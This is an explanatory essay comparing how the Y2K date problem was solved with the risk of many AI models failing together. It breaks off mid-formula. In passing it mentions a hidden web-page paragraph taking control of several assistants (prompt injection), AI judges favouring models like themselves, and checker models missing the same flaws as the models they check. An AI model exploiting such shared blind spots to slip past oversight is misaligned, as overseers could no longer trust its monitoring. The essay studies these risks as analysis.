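# Why the Y2K Computer Problem Could Be Solved, and Whether Correlated AI Failure Shares the Same Features

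## The Y2K problem and the kinds of correlated AI failure

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in how computers handled dates. From the 1950s on, programmers commonly stored only the last two digits of a year, so their programs would read 00 as 1900. During the 1990s, governments and companies came to fear that power grids, banks, airlines and hospitals would all go wrong at the rollover from 1999 to 2000. They spent several years on remediation, which meant finding the systems that would mishandle the new dates and repairing or replacing them, and the trouble at the rollover was scattered and mostly small. People who worry about many AI systems going wrong together have since looked to Y2K as a case in which many separate systems shared one fault and their owners dealt with it in time.

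Leaving out the century saved money. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999) reports that memory for an IBM computer of the early 1960s cost around $1 a byte. Each digit took up one byte, so dropping two digits saved about $2 for every date held in memory. Programmers also had to fit their data onto punched cards that held 80 characters each. Few of them expected the software to last. Martyn Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) quotes Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs in the 1960s and 1970s. As chairman of the US Federal Reserve, he reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had been proud of the space he saved, and that it had never entered his mind that the programs would last more than a few years. They did last, and newer programs had to exchange data with them, so later programmers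 had a reason to keep the short form long after memory became cheap.

Programmers who had never met had taken the same shortcut, so the fault had no single supplier and had not spread through a network. Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's Y2K services internationally for several years, lists personal computers, time locks, switchboards, vending machines, lifts and production lines among the equipment at risk. Anything that checked an expiry date, worked out an age or scheduled its own maintenance might contain the fault. Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed. The fault would appear in all the affected systems within about a day, as midnight passed through the time zones.

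The problem affected some systems years before 2000. In the late 1980s, the retailer Marks and Spencer reportedly turned away a delivery of tinned meat because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. In 1992, Mary Bandar, a 104-year-old from Winona in the United States, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88".

Nobody knows exactly what the Y2K repair cost. Thomas gives a worldwide figure of $300 billion to $500 billion but adds that it is not well evidenced. In *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a Commerce Department study, Brown and Campbell (1999) estimated the US cost at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. Two research firms gave higher US estimates: $134 billion from International Data Corporation, as part of a world total of $320 billion, and $150 billion to $225 billion from the Gartner Group.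 The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists these estimates alongside a Newsweek journalist's worldwide figure of $500 billion, and warns that the true worldwide cost may never be known. Forecasts made before the event were higher. Gartner forecast up to $600 billion, and the software analyst Capers Jones forecast over $1.6 trillion, though his total included more than $300 billion for lawsuits and damages. The estimates probably differ partly because of how they counted replacement systems. Many organisations replaced old systems they might have repaired, and Brown and Campbell note that some of that spending would eventually have happened anyway.

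In its final report, dated 29 February 2000, the Senate Special Committee put the number of reported Y2K problems in the hundreds and found that none had caused serious disruption. Thomas lists many of them. Fifteen nuclear reactors shut down in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. An oil pumping station at Yumurtalik stopped, cutting off supplies to Istanbul. A mistaken Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250, the price of renting one film for a hundred years. The director of the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body under the United Nations, credited millions of officials, managers and technicians with averting a crisis, though people still dispute whether so much spending was necessary.

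The count of failures is almost certainly too low. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the Center, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them. The Senate Special Committee's explanation was that neither companies nor countries gained anything by reporting their own failures. The committee was also writing eight weeks after the rollover, too early to include the worst British case that Thomas describes. From January 2000, a computer system in nine hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from Down's syndrome screening. Women who belonged in the high-risk group were told that they needed no further tests. The fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

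### Failing together

Thomas argues that the Y2K problem differed from earlier software errors because it could make very many systems fail at the same time. This is an example of correlated failure, in which many systems fail at the same time, or on the same inputs, more often (sometimes far more often) than they would by chance if they were independent.

If ten systems each fail on 1% of days and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail on a given day is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. They would all fail together about once every 270,000 trillion years, roughly twenty million times the age of the universe.

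Now suppose that each system still fails on 1% of days, but a tenth of its failures come from a common cause, a single fault, supplier or event that makes all ten systems fail together. All ten then fail together on at least one day in a thousand, or about once every three years. This is 10^17 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent. A decade of records from one system would show about the same failure rate in both cases.

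Even if only a hundredth of the failures had the common cause, all ten systems would still go down together about every 27 years. Adding more systems does not make common-cause failures rarer. With twenty systems instead of ten, the chance that independent systems all fail on the same day falls to 10^-40, but the common-cause figure stays at one day in a thousand. Y2K engineers ran into this problem with the small programmable computers that control factory machinery. Thomas quotes a 1999 warning from the Cooperation Center that a backup controller gave no protection against the date fault, because its design was similar to that of the controller it backed up.

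Systems can also fail together in a cascade, where each failing system causes others to fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI failures might become catastrophic, distinguishes cascades from failures caused by a common weakness and adds that correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade. In 1999 people feared both kinds of failure. Brown and Campbell explained that a date error was not a virus and could not invade other systems, but that a failure at, say, a credit-check facility might stop people from using a credit card that had nothing wrong with it. According to Thomas, those cascades never happened. The largest companies sat in the main supply chains and had given high priority to checking their own systems and the connections between them, and systems in general turned out to be less interdependent than people had feared.

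### Four kinds of AI failure

AI systems can fail together in at least four ways.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-model failure | An outage or bad update in one AI model or provider reaches everyone who relies on it | A provider's servers go down, and a hospital's note-taking tool and a bank's help desk stop in the same minute |
| Shared error | Models from different developers give the same wrong answer or decision | Five employers screen applications with five different models, and all five reject the same qualified person |
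| Shared vulnerability | Many models have the same weakness, so one attack works on all of them | One hidden paragraph on a web page takes control of assistants from several companies |
| Cascade | Each failing system pushes others into failing | A personnel agent enters the wrong job title, the IT agent then grants the wrong access, and the payroll agent pays the wrong salary |

The reach of a shared-model failure depends on how many services rely on the same few models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin AI applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, affecting billions of users in total. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week when the report came out in February. Cost helps to keep the number of such models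 small, because a leading model takes hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If costs keep growing at about 3.5 times a year, the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. Most companies therefore adapt another developer's foundation model, a large, general model that can support many different products, and a fault in that model can reach every product that depends on it. These figures do not show what share of hospitals or banks, for example, rely on the same model, so they cannot supply the shared fraction that the ten-system calculation needs.

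Correlated AI failure can happen without an outage. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of a leading language model with a systematic bias, which would enter decisions about hiring, lending and content moderation all at once. When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture.

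Using AI models from different suppliers may not prevent correlated failure, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random picking would give a match one time in three. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, against 13% for random picking. Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their makers and designs were different. Some wrong answers tempt everybody, so people taking the same test would presumably also match more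 often than chance. Whatever its cause, the overlap makes one model less useful for checking another.

They also simulated a job market in which each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When language models did the ranking, around 20% got none. Some of those rejections are deserved, because a weak candidate should be rejected everywhere, so the simulation shows how similar the decisions were but not how many were wrong.

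Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the probabilities that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, gave for 568 yes-or-no questions. The errors of each pair had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that they moved in step. This slightly overstates how alike the models are, because both errors in a pair are calculated from the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1. All these tests used models that their makers have since superseded. In finance, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, expect shared behaviour to appear as herding. AI agents at rival firms that learned from overlapping data could settle on the same strategy without any agreement and move the market together.

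Models may share weaknesses as well as mistakes. Bengio and colleagues point to evidence that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, and conclude that even models that look independent may share vulnerabilities. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if current trends continue, many agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) will run on a few similar models and so share security holes.

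The office example in the table's last row comes from *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a personnel agent that has to coordinate with IT and finance agents over each new employee. One agent's mistake can spread to the others and grow as they act on it. The paper lists this separately from what it calls monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models fail on the same input. A real event could easily be both. If an update made one popular model misread invoices, that would be a shared-model failure. If suppliers then went unpaid and stopped their deliveries, it would also become a cascade.

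### Five features of Y2K

People were comparing Y2K with AI before 2026. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, presents Thomas's lecture as history worth repeating. The post is about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, and particularly the international coordination this might require. It compares Y2K with the COVID-19 pandemic and suggests some reasons why Y2K went better. Y2K had no adversary, so a bank that had finished its repairs did not then face a new variant of the bug. It had a definite end date. Owners could also move a computer's clock forward to see what would happen if they did nothing.

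One commenter thought this last point must have been decisive. Another stressed that each system needed a single repair, which could be made at any point in a window of about three years, and put ozone depletion and acid rain in the same class of problem. The same commenter estimated that each repair took a few days or weeks, and someone replied with Thomas's story of General Motors in Europe, where Deloitte had to hire an aircraft hangar to house its consultants. Nobody in the thread went through the same list for AI.

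The three features in that discussion are a fixed date, repairs that owners could test, and the absence of an opponent, meaning anyone or anything that looks for a weakness, chooses when to use it and adapts to repairs. A fourth, missing from the thread, is that programmers understood the cause, perhaps because two-digit years were too simple for anyone to think of listing it. The fifth is that a company with a faulty system, such as payroll, could repair it or hire someone who could, and would bear much of the loss itself if it did neither. Writing six weeks before the rollover, Brown and Campbell thought that most firms had enough at stake in their own systems to do the work, and so they expected no disruption of the whole economy.

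## A deadline that was known and could not move

The rollover had three properties that deadlines seldom have together. Anyone could know the date decades ahead. The rollover reached every organisation on the same day, allowing for time zones, and nobody could postpone it, even if repairs were unfinished. Each property helped the repair in a different way, and an AI failure that lacks one might still have another.

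### Counting back from 1 January 2000

Because planners knew the end date, they could work backwards from it. In 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited US federal agencies for Congress, published a guide for them, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, with a page headed "Immovable Deadline and Fixed Schedule". The guide divided the job into five phases: making managers aware, assessing which systems were at risk, renovating those systems, testing them, and putting them into service. Agencies had to finish renovating by mid-1998 to leave enough time for testing and installation. By the end of August 1997, only half of the 24 departments and major agencies had finished their assessments, and the other twelve accounted for about 70% of the expected federal cost. GAO could therefore tell an agency that it was late more than two years before the deadline.

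The schedule also gave agencies a reason to postpone or drop some work. GAO advised them to separate the systems they had to repair from those they could leave until later, and to rank each system partly by when it would first fail. It warned that some agencies might have to cancel new projects to free up staff and money.

Because the 24 agencies all faced the same date, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) could ask them all the same question. Every quarter it asked how many of their mission-critical systems, meaning those an agency could not do its work without, were ready for 2000. *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (Willemssen, 1999), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, gives the results up to March 1999. The December 1999 figure comes from *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (GAO, 2000), a review of what the government had learned.

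| Month | Federal mission-critical systems reported ready |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% |
| August 1997 | 19% |
| November 1997 | 27% |
| February 1998 | 35% |
| May 1998 | 40% |
| August 1998 | 50% |
| November 1998 | 61% |
| February 1999 | 79% |
| March 1999 | 92% |
| December 1999 | 99.9% |

In early 1998 OMB moved the government's target for finishing Y2K repairs from November 1999 to March 1999. Thirteen of the 24 agencies met it. The eleven that missed it included Defense, the Treasury and Transportation, and some of the unfinished systems processed Medicare claims. Because the target had moved, these agencies still had nine months to finish before 2000.

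The share of ready systems rose by 40 percentage points in the eighteen months to November 1998 and by 31 points in the next four months. Some of this speed-up occurred because a system counted as ready only after its last phase of work. But the jump from 79% to 92% just before the target looks like the result of people working to a deadline.

Pressure to meet a date can also produce false reports. The Department of Health and Human Services reported that 54 outside systems Medicare relied on were ready at the end of 1998. According to Willemssen, an independent contractor found problems serious enough that none of them was ready. The early 1999 percentages are therefore probably too high. The December figure has better support, because most of the errors federal agencies reported at the rollover were minor.

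According to Thomas, most private companies also aimed to finish early, by December 1998. He recalls that for a while it seemed governments would have to delay the launch of the euro, planned for January 1999. They launched it on time, but they could have delayed it. A manager who fell behind on Y2K could hire more people, drop other projects or repair fewer systems, but could not postpone the deadline.

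Most companies that replaced their old systems also added new features. When those projects were running out of time before the end of 1999, teams cut testing short. Thomas says the failures that followed were rarely described as Y2K failures.

Commenting on a draft of GAO's 2000 review, OMB described Y2K as a finite problem with a fixed deadline, and therefore much simpler than computer security, where the threat keeps changing. GAO agreed that Y2K was unusual in this way but argued that central leadership would help with security too. According to Slate, the Australian researchers Aidan Davison and John Phillimore similarly argued that political systems cope better with a single event than with a problem that goes on for decades, such as climate change. They also pointed out that the computer industry was used to constant patching, so the date was only part of their explanation.

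### Ignored warnings and early failures

For a long time, knowing the date made almost no difference. Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer, told Columbia Engineering's oral history of Y2K that he raised the problem with his manager at IBM in 1978. The manager replied that it was 22 years away and that somebody would fix it by then. In 1989, de Jager said, still nobody was working on it. In his 1993 article "Doomsday 2000", he wrote that when he asked audiences who was dealing with the problem, he was lucky if one person in ten raised a hand. A 1995 survey of 535 British organisations found that 70% of their computing managers were fully aware of the problem, but only 15% of senior managers were, and only 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

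The deadline was the same in 1978 as in 1998, so it cannot by itself explain why people started work when they did. By the mid-1990s the deadline was much nearer, and some systems had already failed.

Those early failures happened in systems that handled future dates. Besides the tinned meat that Marks and Spencer turned away, Thomas describes an insurer that sent out renewals for cover running from 1996 to 1900. Visa found that 10% of the machines that read its cards could not handle an expiry date in 2000, and asked its member banks to stop issuing such cards for a time. A year after its first deadline for repairs, when an estimated 1.3 million shops and other outlets worldwide could not take the cards, it prepared to fine banks that still had faulty machines. As late as December 1999, card terminals made by Racal and supplied by HSBC began rejecting valid cards across Britain. The terminals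 checked dates four working days ahead, so they were already processing dates in 2000. Retailers put their lost sales at $5 million.

Most of these failures were small, had the same cause as the large ones people feared, and happened while there was still time to look for more. They also helped people judge the repairs, because poor repairs should have led to more and more failures in forward-looking systems during 1999. Thomas told Columbia Engineering that he was fairly confident by the end of that year because he had seen no such increase, though he still stored dried food and filled his baths with water.

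Time zones gave some notice of problems even during the rollover. The American chain Ace Hardware had a store on the Pacific island of Saipan where the customer display showed the year as 1900. The company sent a correction to all its stores before midnight reached the United States.

### What it costs to wait

De Jager's manager had a better argument for delay than he usually gets credit for. Suppose a failure has a probability h of happening in any year and would cause a loss L. Putting off the work that would prevent it for a year then costs about h × L on average. If h is 5% and L is $100 million, the delay costs $5 million, and it makes sense only if it saves more than that. Over ten such years, the chance of at least one failure is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10).

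With a known date, h is zero until the date arrives. If the date is ten years away and the work takes three, an owner can wait seven years without any extra risk. Waiting can even save money. Thomas reports that in 1996 a Y2K repair cost $1 to $2 per line of business software, and people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, it fell to a few pennies because automated tools became very good at the job, which is how some late starters caught up.

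The manager overlooked two things, though. The work kept growing because programmers were still writing software with two-digit years, and nobody knew how long the repairs would take until they had counted what needed repairing. The half of agencies that still had not finished their assessments in 1997 could not tell whether they had already waited too long. A known deadline can make it safe to delay repairs, but delaying the assessment is much riskier.

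When nobody knows the date, every year of delay carries a risk, so the case for starting now is stronger. But each manager is under less pressure to act. If h, the yearly chance of failure, is 5%, a manager who puts the work off for a year has a 95% chance of seeing no failure, and a colleague who did the work has no visible result. Companies that exchange data also have no particular reason to be ready at the same time. In 1999, managers knew the day on which unfinished work would show, and so did auditors, customers and the press.

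### Forecasts are not dates

Nobody can know in advance the date of most correlated AI failures, such as a popular model going down or a bad update reaching every product built on it.

People forecast when AI will become much more capable or more dangerous, but their forecasts differ. *'It's Soon'* (2026), in The Free Press Journal, reports that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He added that he was "updating nearer and nearer". In November 2026 his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The same month, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that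 he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

These people are predicting three different things, none of which is correlated failure itself. Their forecasts are still useful in the waiting calculation. If very capable AI raises the chance of many systems failing together, a forecast that such AI is two years away is a reason to use a larger h. But a planner cannot schedule work backward from a probability spread over several years, and whenever the forecast dates move earlier, anyone who planned around them has less time than they thought.

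### Dates that people set

If AI failures do not come with a date, a company or a government can set a deadline. The most common example is a model's retirement. Companies that sell access to AI models often announce months ahead when they will switch off an old one, so customers have time to test the replacement and switch. The date applies only to users of that model, and the company can postpone it. It may also create a new common cause of failure. If thousands of customers move to the same successor in the same few weeks, any fault in it will affect them all at once.

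A law can set one deadline for many companies, but lawmakers can move it. The duties that the European Union's AI Act places on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for some systems and a year later for others. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were late, which is a fair reason for delay. Still, companies that had done nothing gained sixteen months, while those that had prepared for August 2026 had spent their money early. Some companies will presumably wait longer to prepare for the next deadline.

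Replacing today's encryption is a closer test, because the danger has no known date but governments have set one for the repair. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines, and a powerful enough one could break much of the encryption now in common use. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memo to federal agencies, notes that no such computer is yet known to exist. Microsoft has warned that one could appear within five years.

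The US government originally aimed to migrate to post-quantum cryptography by 2035, a target that Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* traces to a presidential memorandum on national security. In June 2026 President Trump brought the date forward for the most sensitive systems. The White House order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), requires agencies to change how these systems agree on secret keys by 31 December 2030 and how they sign digital documents by 31 December 2031. It excludes national security systems, which have their own programme. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, reported that agencies will work in five phases, from planning in 2026 to full migration in 2035.

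This is planning backwards from a deadline, as in 1997. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026), published at the end of October 2026, quotes the US standards agency's view that the deadlines "leave little margin". It also reports that Canada, Australia, Japan and Britain have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems, and that Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare plan to finish in 2029. The dates are close but not the same, which matters because both ends of an encrypted connection have to support the new method.

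Some data is already at risk because an opponent can copy encrypted files now and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption, a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later". If someone copies a file today that must stay secret for ten years, and such a computer arrives in five, changing the encryption later will not protect the stolen copy. The US standards agency therefore wants agencies to first change the encryption on data that is especially sensitive or must stay secret for a long time.

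People have already moved one of these dates back and another forward. A date that people set can do much of what the rollover did, since planners can count back from it and an auditor can compare everyone against it. But people need a separate reason not to move it. OMB and the agencies had one for the March 1999 target, because they could see that every month of delay would leave a month less before the rollover. If the government postponed the 2030 deadline, nobody could say how much safety had been lost, because nobody knows when the quantum computer will arrive. The European deadline was even easier to postpone, because there was no later day on which everyone would see the result.

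A penalty can substitute for an immovable date, as Visa's fines were meant to, but whoever sets the penalty can usually waive it. The American order also depends on funding from Congress. The order's deadlines are four and five years away, so it is too early to know whether they will be postponed.

### Which AI failures have a date

Shared-model failure has a known date only when a provider retires a model. Users can plan for that date, though they can't be sure it won't change. Outages and faulty updates come without notice, and they are the failures a hospital or bank most needs a backup for.

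Shared error has no date because it is already happening. The models that gave the same wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' tests were already in use when they were tested. If employers use similar models to screen applicants, the loss comes every year, and h is close to 1. This is the strongest reason to start now, but there is no set day when an employer who has done nothing will be found out.

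A shared vulnerability has no fixed failure date, because an attacker chooses when to exploit it. A government could set a deadline for repairing a known weakness, as governments have done with encryption, but not for repairing one that only the attacker has found.

The cascades that people feared in 1999 had a known date only because the first failures were expected at the rollover. An AI cascade that began with a model's retirement would also have a known date, so companies could prepare for it. If it began with an outage or an attack, they would have no more warning of the cascade than of the outage or attack itself.

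## A fault whose cause was understood

Besides knowing the deadline, people had to understand the fault to know what to repair. The Y2K fault was a mistake in subtraction that a programmer could explain in a minute.

Some programs worked out a person's age by subtracting a two-digit year of birth from a two-digit current year. For someone born in 1965, the calculation in 1999 was 99 − 65 = 34, which is correct. In 2000 it became 00 − 65 = −65, whereas four-digit years would have given 2000 − 1965 = 35. Depending on the program, it could then stop, use the negative number in other calculations, or drop the minus sign and continue with an age of 65. Something like this seems to have happened at the German Opera in Berlin, where, Thomas reports, the payroll software treated a child born in 1995 as 95 years old and denied the parents a family subsidy.

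The same error broke sorting and comparison. Because 00 is less than 99, a record from January 2000 sorts ahead of one from December 1999. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept playing the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve because its software treated 99 as later than 00. An expiry check compares two dates, so in 1997 a bank card valid until 00 appeared to have expired long ago. Division could fail too. In 1999 Jeanne Sheldon, who was in charge of Y2K compliance for Microsoft Office, gave The New York Review of Books the example of a factory that measures the speed of its assembly line by dividing the number of widgets by the time elapsed. The line stops when the elapsed time turns negative.

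A few related faults had slightly different causes. The clock chip in many personal computers updated only the last two digits of the year and stored the century separately, normally as 19. Microsoft's DOS operating system accepted no date before 1980, so a machine that started up in "1900" reset itself to a date in 1980. Many owners could fix this by setting the date once, but some PCs from 1994 and 1995 accepted only the years 1994 to 1999, and their owners had to replace the start-up software or the whole machine. Leap years also caused errors, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Programmers who knew only the four-year rule got 2000 right by luck, while those who knew the 100-year rule but not the 400-year rule got it wrong. Other programmers had used 99 to mark the last record in a file, which would cause problems by 1999 at the latest.

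People could also define correct behaviour. In January 1997 the British standards body BSI published four rules: the current date must never interrupt a system's operation; date functions must work the same way before, during and after 2000; the century must be clear wherever systems store or exchange a date; and systems must treat 2000 as a leap year. Contracts and auditors soon cited these rules.

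When people understand why a fault caused a failure in one place, they can prevent the same failure elsewhere. On 31 December 1996, the control system of an aluminium plant subtracted the number of days it had counted that year from 366. The result was zero, but the software accepted only positive numbers, so the plant shut down and its equipment was damaged. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software. Its staff heard about the shutdown, overrode their own system by hand and saved millions of dollars, according to a report by the International Y2K Cooperation Center that Thomas quotes.

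### Searching code by machine

Two-digit years leave recognizable signs in a program's source code. In COBOL, the language of much business software, programmers gave every field a name and a length. A scanner could therefore look for six-digit fields, names containing DATE or YY, and the number 19 where a century might belong, then trace each value to wherever the program compared or subtracted it. Specialist firms sold tools that searched both code and stored data this way.

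Repairs were also standard. An owner could expand every year to four digits, which was thorough but expensive. The cheaper method, windowing, left the data unchanged and added a rule for guessing the century. For example, 00 to 19 could mean 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 could mean 1920 to 1999. Systems that exchanged dates had to use the same window, and each window would eventually run out.

This is why the price of repair fell from $1 or $2 a line to a few pennies. A typical accounting program had hundreds of thousands of lines. Repairing 300,000 lines cost $450,000 at $1.50 a line and $9,000 at three cents. Someone had to pay to develop each tool, but it then worked on any program written in the same language, because the fault was the same everywhere. The shared fault that threatened to make many systems fail at once also made them cheap to repair. The Cooperation Center noted the odd result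 that the countries most dependent on computers started early and paid for the tools, and latecomers benefited.

The tools needed a program's source code, the version that people write and read, and many owners no longer had a reliable copy. Thomas once spoke to 60 departmental IT directors from one of Britain's hundred largest listed companies. None was confident that they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had made changes in private copies, left no notes and moved to other jobs.

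### What the Air Force did not know

The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, a chapter on the US Air Force's Y2K programme, quotes staff at one base who did the work as saying, "The problem wasn't understood." The Air Force's Y2K office said that people "couldn't quantify the risk".

They had a point, especially about embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as alarms, pumps and traffic lights. A chip could cause serious trouble only if it contained a date, mishandled the year 2000, did a job that depended on the century, and controlled something important. Each condition was less likely than the one before. But a faulty chip was hard to find and had to be replaced because it couldn't be repaired. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms.

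Planners in 1998 faced widely differing estimates of how many chips were faulty. Thomas cites research from 1997 in which about 5% of embedded systems failed Y2K tests, with failure rates of 15% in factories and 50% to 80% among the more sophisticated systems. The New York Review of Books reported that most estimates were 1% to 2% of devices, and that nobody would know about the untested ones until they began to fail. The food company Kraft tested 832 factory controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three of those, or 0.4% of the total, had a fault. These groups counted different things, and a device could fail a test merely by printing the wrong year.

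The Air Force responded by checking nearly everything. Staff at one base spent months on an inventory that included whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was ready for 2000, and others were asked about refrigerators and sprinklers. One unit summed up the auditors' position as "If it's got power, check it." Engineers already knew enough to avoid some of this work. Cars and aircraft mostly count miles or running hours and don't need the calendar year. Engineers at one Air Force software centre set up a board to judge how likely each program was to still have a fault, but senior officers would not accept any risk, partly because they feared having to prove in court that they had tried everything.

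The arithmetic was clear, but it was not clear which systems contained the fault or what it would break. Knowing the arithmetic still helped with a chip that nobody had examined, because every inspector could check whether the device used the year and what it did with 00. Programmers who spoke to The New York Review of Books in mid-1999 were very calm, and Charles Simonyi of Microsoft rated his concern at zero out of ten. They were about right, though much of the repair was complete by then.

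### Measuring how alike models are

Nobody has found a fault, like the two-digit year in the Y2K problem, that explains why AI models fail together. Researchers have instead measured how often they do.

Simply counting how often two models are both right or both wrong is misleading, because good models agree a lot by chance. Suppose that two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and have nothing to do with each other. Both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree 82% of the time. The usual correction is

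similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models actually agree 94% of the time, their agreement exceeds chance by 0.12 out of a possible 0.18, so their similarity is 0.67. Independent models would score 0, and models that were right and wrong on exactly the same questions would score 1.

This version counts two models as agreeing even when they give different wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected that and also accounted for the probability each model gave each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions made the models only slightly more alike, so the researchers doubted that difficulty explained the trend.

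The researchers were worried about using one AI model to oversee another. Nine models marked the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the results were adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, where the right answers were known, the smaller Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%.

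*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) calculates the chance that a model writes a flaw and a checker misses it as the writer's flaw rate times the checker's miss rate, plus the covariance of the two, which measures how far they struggle with the same cases. If a model writes flawed code on 10% of tasks and the checker misses 10% of flaws, flawed code gets through on 1% of tasks when their failures are independent, but on 10% when both always fail on the same difficult tenth of tasks. Ghanem hypothesizes that models that write, defend and attack software all fail together, but nobody has measured all three roles at once.

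How much of the measured similarity is real depends on what researchers compare it with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models which succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than the formula predicts, even if nothing else connects them. The figures in the example above could arise this way if both models always got the same six in seven questions right and each independently had a 30% chance of getting any other question right. Each model would then be 90% accurate, they would agree 94% of the time, and the similarity would again be 0.67. Researchers can also make the opposite error. With only a few models to compare, they may attribute agreement to the difficulty of the questions when it comes from the models.

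When two models are wrong about the same patient, the reason matters a great deal to anyone trying to fix the problem, though it makes no difference to the hospital that relies on them. Somebody might remove a flaw that the models share, but there is no flaw to find if the question is simply hard.

Some apparent similarity between models' errors comes from the test itself. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in their errors was a preference for certain answer letters. When the options changed places, the pattern stayed with the letter. Little of the pattern remained without one small model.

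Letter preference cannot fully explain why models choose the same wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Company or capability

The evidence is mixed on whether models fail together mainly because they come from the same company, which would at least be an identifiable cause. Kim and colleagues calculated how much each feature of a pair of models added to the rate at which they gave the same wrong answer. On the leaderboard with 71 models, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added more than 13. On the leaderboard with 349 models, a shared company added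 about 7 points, a shared basic design about 8, and the same difference in accuracy about 5. Together, all the features they included explained 61% of the variation between pairs on the smaller leaderboard but only 34% on the larger one.

Outsiders can see little of what connects AI models. For example, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, but the researchers knew of no published connection between the two.

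In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in trading. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied in price trends, volatility and analysts' views, and recorded what each would buy or sell. They then removed the part of each decision that responded sensibly to the gap between the price and the true value, and compared the remainders across all 21 pairs of models. The remainders were more similar in pairs of more capable models. Sharing a provider made no significant difference.

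That second result is weaker than it sounds because the models came from four companies, with no more than two from each, so at most three of the 21 pairs shared a provider. Kim and colleagues had far more pairs and did find a modest effect. In both studies, more accurate or capable models tended to be more similar across companies.

Ross and colleagues also show why adding models does not remove the shared part. If each model's leftover has variance σ² and the average correlation between models is ρ, the variance of the average of N models is

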